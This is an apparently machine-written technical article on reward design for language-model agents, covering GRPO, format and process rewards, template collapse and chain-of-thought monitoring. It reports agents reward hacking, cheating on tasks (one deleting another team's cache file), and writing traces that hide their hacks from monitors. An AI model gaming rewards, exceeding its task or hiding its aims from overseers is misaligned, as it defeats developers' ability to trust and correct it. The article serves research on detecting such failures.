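# Rewarding reasoning in language-model agents: format rewards, process rewards and the risk of distorting behaviour

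## How reward trains a language-model agent, and where its reasoning fits

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. At each step, it reads a description of its situation and writes some text. A program such as a game, a browser or a command line carries out any command in the text and returns the result for the model to read next. Most agents also write some reasoning before each command, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, which the program ignores.

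Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a judge scores each attempt with a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Usually the reward depends only on whether the agent finished the task, so the agent's written reasoning (its trace) receives no separate reward. Researchers have tried rewarding the trace separately, with mixed results that the details of the training loop explain.

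### One episode of Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push against a wall can make the puzzle unsolvable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Sokoban and a simulated web shop as two of the four test environments in *RAGEN*, a system for training language-model agents.

In a simple puzzle, an agent must move a player to push a single box onto a target two squares above it. The player starts immediately to the left of the box, and to the right of the box is one free square and then a wall. The agent receives this layout as a grid of text symbols. The grid and the history of any earlier turns make up the *state*. The agent writes a reasoning trace between one pair of tags, perhaps saying that the box has to go up, so the player must get beneath it. Between a second pair of tags it writes an *action*,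 "down, right". The game executes the two moves and returns a new grid, the next *observation*. On its second turn, the agent writes that the box is now directly above the player and gives the action "up, up". The box reaches the target, the episode ends, and the game gives a *reward* of 1. If the agent runs out of turns, the reward is 0. The whole record, from first grid to final reward, is a *trajectory*.

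A shopping agent goes through the same loop, with web pages instead of grids and clicks instead of moves. The reward at the end depends on whether it bought the right thing. Some environments also give small rewards along the way, and the trajectory's reward is then the sum of all of them.

The same episode can also be described token by token, where a token is a word or word fragment. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard formalisation, in which the state is the prompt plus every token the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The reward is zero until the end. At this level, a word of reasoning and a word of a command are both actions, and most training methods treat them the same way.

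### From reward to update

The training algorithm adjusts the model according to how an attempt's reward compares with a baseline. In older methods such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the baseline comes from a second model, the critic, which is trained to estimate how well an attempt should go. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, doesn't use a critic. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and their average reward is the baseline. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GRPO is rapidly becoming the standard method for agents.

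For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the *advantage* of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the agent tries the puzzle above four times and solves it once. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The successful attempt gets $0.75 / 0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each failure gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$.

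| Attempt | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Went beneath the box and pushed it up twice | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Pushed the box right, against the wall | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Reasoned correctly, went beneath the box, then wandered off until its turns ran out | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Walked back and forth | 0 | −0.58 |

Implementations vary. Software that divides by three instead of four when it computes the standard deviation gets 1.5 and −0.5. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves the division out, which gives 0.75 and −0.25. The signs are the same in every version, and so is the ratio of three to one. (Had all four attempts earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero.)

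The update then raises or lowers the probability of what the model wrote. In the form that Wang and colleagues used for RAGEN, token $t$ of attempt $i$ contributes the term

$$L_{i,t} = \min\left[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right]$$

and training maximises an average of these terms, first over the tokens within each attempt and then over the attempts in the group. Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the updated model gives to the token, divided by the probability the model gave it when it wrote the attempt. A positive advantage pushes that ratio up and a negative one pushes it down. The clipping stops the push once the ratio has moved by more than $\varepsilon$, so that no single batch changes the model too much. Many implementations also subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

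Averaging within each attempt first gives every attempt the same total weight, so each token of a long attempt gets a smaller push than each token of a short one. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) instead averages over all the tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight and long attempts more weight in total. A developer who adds no reward for reasoning therefore still chooses, through the averaging method, how hard training pushes on long traces.

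### Reasoning receives the same advantage as action

The advantage $A_i$ has no token index, so every token the model generated gets the same value. Training code masks out the observations because the model did not write them. *Self-Credit* (2026) has a typical set-up, in which each turn consists of a thinking trace, an action and an observation, and the advantage applies equally to all tokens in the thinking and the action.

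Outcome reward therefore already shapes reasoning. In attempt 1, the sentence about getting beneath the box becomes more likely, along with the moves. A nonsensical sentence would have become more likely by the same amount, as long as the moves were right. In attempt 3, the same sensible sentence becomes less likely because the agent later wandered off. *ProCAP* (2026) identifies this as a general limitation of GRPO in long tasks, where it rewards harmful turns in successful episodes and penalises useful turns in failed ones.

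Over many groups, some of these errors cancel. If the agent solves the puzzle more often after a sound trace than after a muddled one, training on average makes sound traces more likely. But if the agent would have found the right moves anyway, or if luck decides most episodes, both kinds of trace receive the same average reward, so outcome reward does not reinforce sound traces over muddled ones.

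Noise can hide even a real difference. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) estimates that a single-turn reasoning problem takes roughly a thousand to ten thousand tokens, while an agent's trajectory takes a hundred thousand to a million, over ten to a hundred turns or more. With a hundred turns and a reward of either 0 or 1, it estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about a hundred times worse than in the single-turn case. Several newer methods give different turns different credit, but *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) notes that most of them still do not separate the reasoning tokens from the action tokens within a turn.

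### What a developer can pay for

An *outcome reward* depends only on whether, or how well, the agent completed the task. Examples are a reward of 1 for solving a Sokoban puzzle and a point for code that passes its tests.

A *format reward* is a reward or penalty for the layout of the output. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.1 whenever an output lacked the required structure of a reasoning block followed by an answer block. A simple pattern-matching rule can check for this structure, but not whether the text in the reasoning block makes sense.

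A *process reward* is given for intermediate steps or turns. In the Sokoban example, a developer might give a reward of 0.2 for each turn that leaves the puzzle solvable. Attempt 3 would then receive some reward for its good start, while attempt 2, which made the puzzle unsolvable on its first turn, would receive none. When no simple rule can be used to score a step, developers often train a separate model to do so, called a *process reward model*.

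Extra reward terms are attractive because a single number at the end of a long episode is a weak signal, and a reward every turn is a much denser one. But the per-turn reward in Sokoban shows how they can encourage the wrong behaviour. An agent that walks back and forth for five turns, leaving the puzzle solvable each time, collects 1.0. Solving it in two turns earns 0.4 plus the final 1, for a total of 1.4, so solving is still the better choice. If the per-turn reward is raised to 0.4, walking back and forth earns 2.0 and solving earns only 1.8. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that each added term gives the model something new to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to exploit because they offer fewer degrees of freedom.

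### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means getting high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Both definitions distinguish the true objective, which nobody can write down in full, from the proxy that the training code computes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says hacking happens when optimisation shifts a model towards outputs that score well on the proxy and worse on the true objective. This account also covers reasoning, since a checker that looks only at the final answer gives a valid derivation and a fabricated one the same score.

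Recent models still have this problem. At the start of December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It lists the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported rates at the other end of the range, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent assigned to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

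The intervals around these rates are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose rate was 4.1%), so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is meaningful. The test cannot establish which training rewards produced the behaviour, because it only measures how finished models behave.

That requires researchers to train a model themselves, on a reward whose flaw they know in advance. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, did so with small grid puzzles that earlier safety researchers had built for the purpose. Each puzzle has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and some also have a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. In *Boat Race*, the designer wants the agent to complete laps, but the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It can therefore earn reward without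 completing a lap by repeatedly stepping onto one arrow tile and back off.

Çağatan and Zhao trained four open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of four. Before training, all of them scored near the floor and showed no comparable gap between the two rewards. Training made them competent at the wrong thing. In *Boat Race* the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached an observed reward of about 22 while the hidden reward ended near 0, where completing laps would have brought it to around 50. (Budget limits cut the largest model's runs short.)

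Their explanation matters for rewards on reasoning too, because GRPO can only compare attempts that the model actually makes. These models could read the grid well enough to find the nearest source of reward at once, so they never sampled a full lap, and GRPO had none to favour. In a second puzzle, *Absent Supervisor*, where a short cut goes unpunished when nobody is watching, the two researchers tried giving finer credit to individual steps, prompting the model to explore, and letting it see ten past steps instead of two. The exploration prompt delayed the exploit, but none of the three prevented it. A bonus for randomness did nothing at a low setting and produced gibberish at a high one. These are toy environments, and on one of the four puzzles training worked as intended. Still, if a model never produces the behaviour a developer wants, redistributing credit among the behaviours it does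 produce will not produce it.

### Three ways to distort behaviour

When a developer adds a reward term for reasoning, a *distortion* is any unwanted effect of that term. Three kinds call for different checks.

The agent may get worse at the task. A Sokoban agent under pressure to write long traces could use up its token budget before moving the box. Çağatan and Zhao saw something comparable in a puzzle about reaching a goal on an island. The agent lost one point per step, and falling in the water ended the episode. Smaller models scored better by falling in early than by searching for a long time without reaching the goal, and they learned to head for the water. This kind of damage is the easiest to notice because the success rate falls.

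The agent may instead game the reasoning term, raising its reasoning score without raising its success rate. Yang and colleagues warn of models that insert transition words and logical markers to imitate rigorous reasoning without doing any. In Sokoban, an agent might start every turn by saying it will consider the walls carefully, whatever the grid looks like.

The reasoning may also stop reflecting the action. For example, the model may write that the player must get beneath the box, then push the box to the right. This can happen even when the moves are correct, if the model chooses them in some other way and the trace only gives a plausible justification. Neither the success rate nor a grader who reads only the trace will catch this. Someone has to compare the trace with what the agent did, and preferably test whether changing one changes the other.

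### What good reasoning is for

How much each distortion matters depends on why the developer wanted good traces to begin with.

One reason is performance. In the untrained version of *Boat Race*, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model built to reason at length, completed laps and reached a hidden reward of 48.4. The related Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9.1, and only 22.0 when the prompt told it to complete laps. The two models were also trained differently, so the comparison only suggests that reasoning helped. A developer who cares only about performance can accept a strange or unreadable trace if the agent wins, and has little reason to reward anything beyond the outcome unless the outcome signal is too weak to learn from.

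Generalisation is a more demanding aim. The hope is that an agent will cope with a new Sokoban layout if it has learned to work out why a push is safe, rather than memorised openings. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning traces helped generalisation in a one-turn gambling task but had mixed or marginal effects in Sokoban. Memorised openings also succeed on the training puzzles, so success there is a poor guide to generalisation, and the reward has to favour reasoning that depends on the particular grid.

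People also want to read traces for oversight. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor that reads an agent's full reasoning and actions to find cheating in evaluations. Çağatan and Zhao's study gives two small examples of what traces can add. When OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fell into the *Boat Race* loop, it mentioned in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, but it carried on. In a puzzle that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent safety score, but its trace showed that it had mistaken the off-switch for an item to collect. For oversight, a trace has to be accurate even when it reflects badly on the agent. Rewarding traces that *look* careful could make them less accurate, even while it helps with the other two aims.

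All three aims face the same obstacle, which is that reward alone may not reflect whether the reasoning was good. When Wang and colleagues read their own agents' traces, they found incoherent or invented reasoning in episodes that had earned high reward. They suggested a small format penalty as one possible step, and partial credit for partly correct work as a direction for later research. They left open how to "consistently reinforce useful reasoning".

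## Checking what outcome-only training has done to the reasoning

A developer who plans to reward reasoning should first find out whether training on outcomes has harmed it, and how, because different kinds of harm have different remedies. The traces may have become shorter. They may have become generic, so that the agent writes much the same thing whatever the situation. Or they may look sensible while the agent does something else. Success rates don't reveal any of this. (Reinforcement learning isn't the only possible cause, either. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) showed that ordinary fine-tuning on examples without reasoning can leave a model with empty or incomplete traces, while its final-answer scores give little sign of the change.)

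### Traces that get shorter

The RAGEN experiments had a simple set-up. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on Sokoban and two other games. In Frozen Lake, the player has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes. In Bandit, the agent chooses once between two options. One always gives a reward of 0.15, while the other gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, so the second is better on average. The options have names, such as "teacher" and "engineer", that hint at which one is risky. Each round of training used 16 attempts at each of eight starting positions. Apart from a small penalty for missing tags, the reward did not depend on the reasoning.

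The agents wrote less and less. These are the average token counts that Wang and colleagues reported:

| Task | Before training | After 100 rounds | After 200 rounds | Agent trained without reasoning, after 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 66.0 | 25.6 | 17.6 | 12.4 |
| Bandit with misleading names | 68.8 | 33.7 | 30.7 | 13.0 |
| Sokoban | 307.1 | 104.6 | 89.5 | 60.0 |

The no-reasoning agent's counts, in the last column, aren't zero, so the counts evidently include the action and its tags as well as the reasoning. If so, the reasoning shrank by a larger proportion than the totals in the table. With the no-reasoning agent's counts subtracted, it fell from about 240 tokens to about 30 in Sokoban, and from about 53 to about 5 in Bandit.

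The remaining reasoning was also repetitive. In a version of Bandit with options called Dragon and Phoenix, the untrained model generated guesses about what each creature symbolises. After 150 rounds of training, its output was mostly a statement that it would choose Dragon, followed by that choice. Wang and colleagues call this the "Echo Trap". They found that a drop in the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task is an easily computed early warning of the wider collapse in training. In one Frozen Lake run, the spread dropped sharply at round 40, and the average reward collapsed at round 90.

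### Defect or sensible economy?

Short traces aren't necessarily bad. If the agent no longer needs to write anything down, writing less saves time and money. One way to check whether it still needs to is to train a second agent that never reasons and compare the two.

Reasoning helped in Bandit. With names not seen in training, the agent with reasoning chose correctly 100% of the time and the agent without it 81% of the time. With misleading names, the figures were 68% and 56%. Reasoning had no clear benefit in Sokoban, where the agent with reasoning solved 21.5% of puzzles and the agent without it solved 20.7%. On puzzles drawn with unfamiliar symbols, the agent without reasoning did better, solving 26.2% compared with 18.8%. Each figure comes from 256 test puzzles, so even that gap is only about twice what chance would typically produce.

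Another of the team's results supports the economy view. They fine-tuned a model on 1,000 Sokoban solutions from a search program, which listed the moves without any reasoning, and it solved 74.6% of puzzles. Evidently these small puzzles don't require written reasoning. But the agent trained by reinforcement learning was failing four puzzles in five, so it can't have stopped reasoning because it had mastered the game. The Bandit result fits neither view well. The agent trained on that game ended up writing almost no reasoning and still did better than the one that had never reasoned. Perhaps reasoning mattered early on, while the agent was learning what the names meant.

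Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the fading. One is that the games' actions are so simple that shallow strategies are good enough. The longer traces in the misleading version of Bandit, where shallow association fails, fit this explanation. The other is that a reward at the end of an episode is often the same for coherent reasoning as for lucky trial and error.

They give a three-turn Sokoban episode as an example of such luck. The player stood directly beneath the box, and the target was one square up and one square right of the box. The agent wrote that it had reached the target and now had to push it, and it moved right, right, up. A wall blocked the first two moves, and the third happened to push the box into the target's row. Next the agent wrote that it would push the box on its left, though the box was directly above it. It moved left, left, up, which by chance put it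 in line with the box. On the third turn it pushed right and solved the puzzle. The final reward counted in favour of all three traces, though two of them were wrong about where things were.

RAGEN's comparison covers one small model and a handful of games. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, looked at 40 kinds of single-turn puzzle, mainly with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They added a direct test of whether the model uses its trace, which is to cut the trace short and make the model answer early. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's eventual answer after the first $k$ tokens of a trace, and $p_T$ its probability after all $T$ tokens. Their score, the *causal importance of reasoning*, is

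$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A score near zero means that the model was about as committed to its answer before reasoning as after. A second score, *sufficiency*, tests whether an outside reader could follow the trace. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer from the trace, gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, and checked whether it reached the same answer with and without seeing the question.

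Training on outcomes made the model more accurate, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both scores rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. The traces gained worked calculations on geometry problems, but on a matrix-manipulation task they shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices, even as accuracy improved.

Yu and colleagues then trained a second model on each task to answer directly. On tasks where both scores ended up low, the direct model was about 5 points more accurate on average, so the reasoning was not improving accuracy. On tasks where at least one score was high, the reasoning model was ahead by 18 points.

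Their next experiment complicates the explanation that this is economy again. They took eight tasks on which both scores were near zero and, before reinforcement learning, showed the model worked traces from OpenAI's o3-mini with the final answers left out. Without these examples, causal importance ended at 0.05 and accuracy at about 30%. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4, and with the larger sets, accuracy ended between roughly 50% and 63%. Some of this gain may come from o3-mini's knowledge of how to solve the puzzles, but reasoning could still help on these tasks. The model just hadn't been producing any good enough for the reward to favour. So fading can be economical given the reasoning a model already has, and still leave the model well below what it could achieve. Showing the model a small set of good examples can reveal whether better reasoning would help, which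 a direct-answer run can't do.

### Template collapse

A reasoning trace can also keep its length and variety while having nothing to do with the situation. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the first study, calls this *template collapse* and argues that developers miss it because they track the wrong metric.

That number is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's text is. Developers tend to take low entropy as a sign that the model is repeating itself, and steady entropy as a sign of health. Let $X$ be everything the agent has read before it reasons, and $Z$ the trace it then writes. The total variety of the traces splits into two parts:

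$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The first part, $I(X;Z)$, is the *mutual information* between situation and trace, or how much a reader can learn from the trace about which situation the agent was in. The second part, $H(Z \mid X)$, is the variety among traces written for the same situation, which the usual entropy measures track. For example, a Sokoban agent might begin each turn with one of a hundred stock remarks about planning ahead, picked at random. Its traces vary a great deal, so their entropy is high, but they carry no information about the puzzle.

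Nobody can compute mutual information exactly for long texts, so Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate it with a matching test. They take a batch of prompts and the traces the model wrote for them, then calculate how probable the model finds each trace under every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the input, a trace should usually be most probable under the prompt that produced it. The test reuses attempts from training and needs no other model.

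Here is how it would work on a batch of four Sokoban puzzles, with invented numbers. Each entry is the log-probability of a whole trace, so a value closer to zero means more probable text.

| Trace | Puzzle A | Puzzle B | Puzzle C | Puzzle D | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for A: the box is by the left wall, so go round to its right | −30.0 | −38.0 | −41.0 | −36.0 | A (correct) |
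| Written for B: consider the walls carefully and plan ahead | −24.0 | −24.2 | −23.9 | −24.1 | C (wrong) |

The model assigns the first trace a probability about 400 times higher under puzzle A than under the runner-up, D. The second trace fits all four puzzles about equally well, and C scores highest by chance. If every trace were like the second one, the test would pick the right puzzle a quarter of the time. With 64 prompts in the batch, chance accuracy is 1/64, or 1.6%. The main experiments used eight prompts, so chance accuracy was 12.5%.

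A finer version of the test measures the size of the gap. If $L_{i,j}$ is the log-probability under prompt $j$ of a trace written for prompt $i$, and there are $P$ prompts, the trace scores

$$L_{i,i} - \log\Big(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} e^{L_{i,j}}\Big)$$

The first trace scores about 1.38, close to the maximum of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The second scores −0.16, which is close to nothing.

In Wang, Gui and colleagues' training runs, mostly with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, matching accuracy fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, their best estimate of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with the success rate. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14, so higher entropy was, if anything, associated with slightly lower success.

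A correlation of 0.39 is useful but modest. In one of the paper's comparisons on Sokoban, the setting with the highest success rate (45%) had the lowest matching accuracy (36%). Another setting had the highest matching accuracy (91%) but a success rate of only 16%, and training collapsed. An agent could also pass the test easily by copying out the grid and then ignoring it. So a low score is a reason to worry, but a high one doesn't establish that the reasoning is good. Checking the format is even less informative, since some runs produced correctly tagged output almost every time and still had low mutual information.

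### Low-variance prompts and a remedy without a reasoning reward

Wang, Gui and colleagues offer an explanation for why training would make traces generic. When all attempts at a puzzle earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the task gives the model nothing to learn from. But the training objective usually has two other terms, a penalty for drifting away from the reference model and a bonus for randomness, which still change the model in much the same way whatever the puzzle is. If many puzzles in a batch are too easy or too hard for the attempts to earn different rewards, these terms dominate the update, and the differences between the agent's responses to different puzzles gradually disappear.

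In their notation, the task's contribution to the update for prompt $x$ obeys

$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le C\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R \mid X = x)}$$

where $R$ is the reward, the variance is over attempts at that prompt, and $C$ is a constant. When they sorted prompts by this variance, the task's contribution grew with it, while that of the other two terms stayed flat.

GRPO has a further problem here. Because it divides by the standard deviation, a trivial difference in score can affect training as strongly as a real success. The Sokoban environment deducts 0.1 per move. Suppose four attempts all fail, and three score −1.0 while the fourth scores −0.9 because it made one move fewer. The fourth attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same advantages as in the earlier example, where one attempt in four solved the puzzle.

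To test the explanation, the team trained four agents, each on only a quarter of the prompts in every batch, ranked by reward variance. The agent trained on the highest-variance quarter solved 21.1% of Sokoban puzzles, and the one trained on the lowest solved 11.0%. That gap is unsurprising, since on any theory agents learn little from prompts without reward differences. The mutual information estimate also fell, from 0.95 to 0.73, which is more specific evidence for the explanation. It is less clear that both extra terms are to blame. The randomness bonus seems a more likely cause than the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The reference model's traces also depend on the input, so that penalty should preserve some of the dependence.

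The remedy is to drop the uninformative prompts before each update. The method ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 90% of the total variance. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 4, 2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the total is 13 and the threshold is 11.7. The first three add up to 12, so the method drops the other five. In one Sokoban run it kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of eight. The method also cut the time per training step by 26% to 41%.

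With PPO, filtering raised the peak success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% in Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% in Frozen Lake. It made almost no difference on two mathematical tasks where the agent already scored above 90%. The size of the Sokoban gain is uncertain, because it ranges from 3 to 20 points in other comparisons in the same paper. Filtering made some combinations worse, such as GRPO on Frozen Lake, where the success rate fell from 70.9% to 67.9%.

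Filtering works best when some prompts have much more reward variance than others. A developer can check this on a single batch by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' reward variances by their mean. This ratio was above 1.1 in two Sokoban settings where filtering helped, and 0.33 in a Frozen Lake setting where filtering lowered performance by 5 points. Filtering also stops helping when the environment is so random that reward differences are mostly due to chance.

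Filtering is attractive to someone considering rewarding reasoning because it adds nothing to the reward. Wang, Gui and colleagues use mutual information only as a measurement, so the agent gains nothing by raising it. They warn, however, that a capable model might learn to inflate the variance of its rewards. Outputs also got shorter in all eight of the training runs whose lengths they plotted, including a Sokoban run that used filtering.

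### Traces that leave out what the agent is doing

The most worrying failure for oversight is a trace that is detailed, specific to the input and misleading. To study it, researchers need to know what the reward favours. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) therefore wrote two rewards for each of three tasks, one that matched the instructions and one that contradicted them.

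| Task | Instruction | What the flawed reward pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Judging | Score two answers fairly, where people liked both equally | Giving about 90% of the preference to the answer from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude |
| Coding | Write a program that passes every test | Passing at least one test and failing at least one |

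They trained three open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, once with each reward. Neither reward depended on the reasoning trace. A monitor, GPT-5.6-luna, then read the instructions and the trace, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task.

The models trained on the flawed rewards hacked in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for those trained on the correct ones. The monitor caught only about 18% of the hacks. On the length task, the models reasoned about keeping within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much as it allowed. On the judging task, they rarely mentioned any bias towards Gemini, and the monitor caught almost nothing. On the coding task, the monitor did well when the trace contained a draft of the program that it could check for bugs. But in some runs the traces had shrunk to phrases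 like "Output code", which gave the monitor nothing to check.

Yan and Hewitt repeated the length task without the word limit in the prompt, to check whether the models had been confused by a reward that contradicted their instructions. Two of the three models became even harder to monitor. The third, gpt-oss-120b, became easier to monitor because it tended to list many topics to cover, which the monitor treated as a sign of a long answer.

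A misleading trace can still influence the output. Yan and Hewitt gave traces from the flawed-reward models to the original, untrained models and had those models write the output. On the length task, the untrained models exceeded the limit about 90% of the time. The traces clearly influenced the output, probably through those long lists of topics, although the aim never appeared in them. A developer therefore has to check separately whether a trace influences the action and whether a reader can predict the action from it. Yu and colleagues' truncation test checks only for influence.

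These are single-response tasks with blatantly wrong rewards, so the 18% figure may not carry over to long agent episodes or subtler flaws. The coding results also varied a great deal between repeated runs. The experiment does show that a flawed outcome reward can make the trace misleading, even without direct training pressure on the trace.

### Describing the reward to the model

Yan and Hewitt's remedy, *reward description training*, doesn't reward the trace either. They observe that models mostly discuss what is in their prompt, so models might also discuss what the reward actually favours if the prompt described it. A developer who knew about a flaw in the reward would fix it, so the method has to derive the description from the training run itself.

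During a first run, the developer saves attempts at 50 set-aside prompts and their rewards. Another language model looks at the five prompts with the most varied rewards and proposes eight descriptions of what earns a high score. The developer tries each description in the original model's prompt and keeps the one that raises the model's reward most. For the length task, one chosen description was that high reward went to responses "exceeding the 1,351-word limit".

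Training then starts again from the original model, with the description added to the prompt. The description is left out when the update is computed, so the model learns to write the same kind of trace without being shown the description. In early trials, the model mentioned the description in nearly every attempt. Because high- and low-scoring attempts both mentioned it, training did not favour mentioning it. Yan and Hewitt solved this by adding the description to the prompt for only half the attempts in each group.

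The monitor's catch rate rose from 18% to 85%. A combined score that also penalises false alarms on correctly trained models rose from 0.17 to 0.59, where 1 is a perfect monitor. On the coding task, one model now wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution". The hack rate fell only from 87% to 79%, and most of that drop came from one model on the length task. The method therefore helps developers detect a bad reward, but they still have to fix it themselves.

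The monitor can raise false alarms when the reward is correct. On the judging task, the description of the correct reward included an instruction to score the two answers as close to equal as possible, regardless of quality. Models trained with this reward repeated the instruction in their traces, and the monitor flagged them, although they were doing what the developers wanted.

### Why useless text gets reinforced

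The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that we should expect training to preserve text that does nothing. An update reinforces every token of a successful attempt, so text that correlates with success spreads whether or not it causes the success. The essay compares this text to a vestigial organ.

Its main example is a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The reward secretly favours approving every Canadian applicant and rejecting every American. At first the model writes a conventional assessment of income and expenses, and sometimes approves a Canadian by chance. Training reinforces that decision along with the assessment that preceded it. Eventually the model learns to base its decisions directly on nationality without mentioning it. A trace that mentioned nationality would now earn no more than one that didn't, so there is no longer any pressure to mention it or to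 delete the paragraphs about income.

If that's right, the trained model should be able to apply the hidden rule without a trace. Andy Arditi, who had worked on the original loan experiment, tested this by forcing the model to answer immediately. Its decisions followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% when the prompt no longer asked for an analysis, compared with 99.5% when it wrote a trace. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model had learned to apply much of the rule without writing anything first.

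The essay attributes the remaining drop to the unfamiliar format, but it could equally mean that the model still relied on its trace to some extent. Another result from the loan experiment suggests the latter. Changing the applicant's nationality while keeping the original trace left about 85% of decisions the same. The model seems to have based its decisions on the trace, even though nationality had influenced what it wrote there. "Vestigial" is too strong a word for such a trace, but the trace would still mislead anyone who took its paragraphs about income at face value.

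The shrinking traces in RAGEN are in some tension with this account, which doesn't explain why useless text would disappear if it had no effect on the reward. Most likely, length does sometimes reduce the reward. The essay itself suggests that a model with a long trace may run out of room before it answers, and training then discourages long traces. In RAGEN, an agent that never reached its answer would also have incurred the format penalty. Whether useless reasoning shrinks or survives may therefore depend on details such as the token limit. One reader of the essay suggested that an explicit length penalty would get rid of useless reasoning. The essay's author agreed that it might, but worried that it would also encourage models to pack hidden meanings into fewer words.

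Harder tasks might help, since a model that needs its trace may be more likely to write down what matters. Anthropic trained Claude on such tasks to try to make its traces more faithful. According to *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, the share of traces that mentioned using a leaked answer rose slightly but soon levelled off.

### What to compare a reasoning reward with

A run that rewards outcomes alone is not a neutral baseline for judging a new reward for reasoning, because its traces may be shorter, more generic or less honest by the end than they were at the start. Suppose a new reward term leaves a Sokoban agent with 100 tokens of reasoning per attempt. That looks like a success compared with RAGEN's outcome-only agent, which uses about 30, and a loss compared with the untrained model, which uses about 240, but neither comparison shows whether the 100 tokens are useful.

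A fairer comparison would also apply the truncation and matching tests to the model as it was before training and to a version trained to answer directly. It would also try simpler remedies, such as filtering out uninformative prompts or showing the model 64 good examples. If one of these restores the reasoning, the developer can avoid adding a reward term that the agent might learn to game.

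## Adding a reward term: what changes the best policy and what does not

Suppose a developer supplements the outcome reward with a bonus of 0.1 for every turn that contains a well-formed reasoning block, with no limit on the total. An agent that solves the earlier Sokoban puzzle in two turns then earns 1.2, of which 0.2 is bonus. An agent that writes padding in its reasoning blocks and never moves the box earns 1.0 after ten turns and 1.3 after thirteen, which is more than the agent that solved the puzzle. An agent can earn even more by padding until the last permitted turn and then solving the puzzle, which earns 3.0 if the limit is 20 turns. This policy has a perfect success rate, so the higher cost of running the agent might be the only problem the developer notices.

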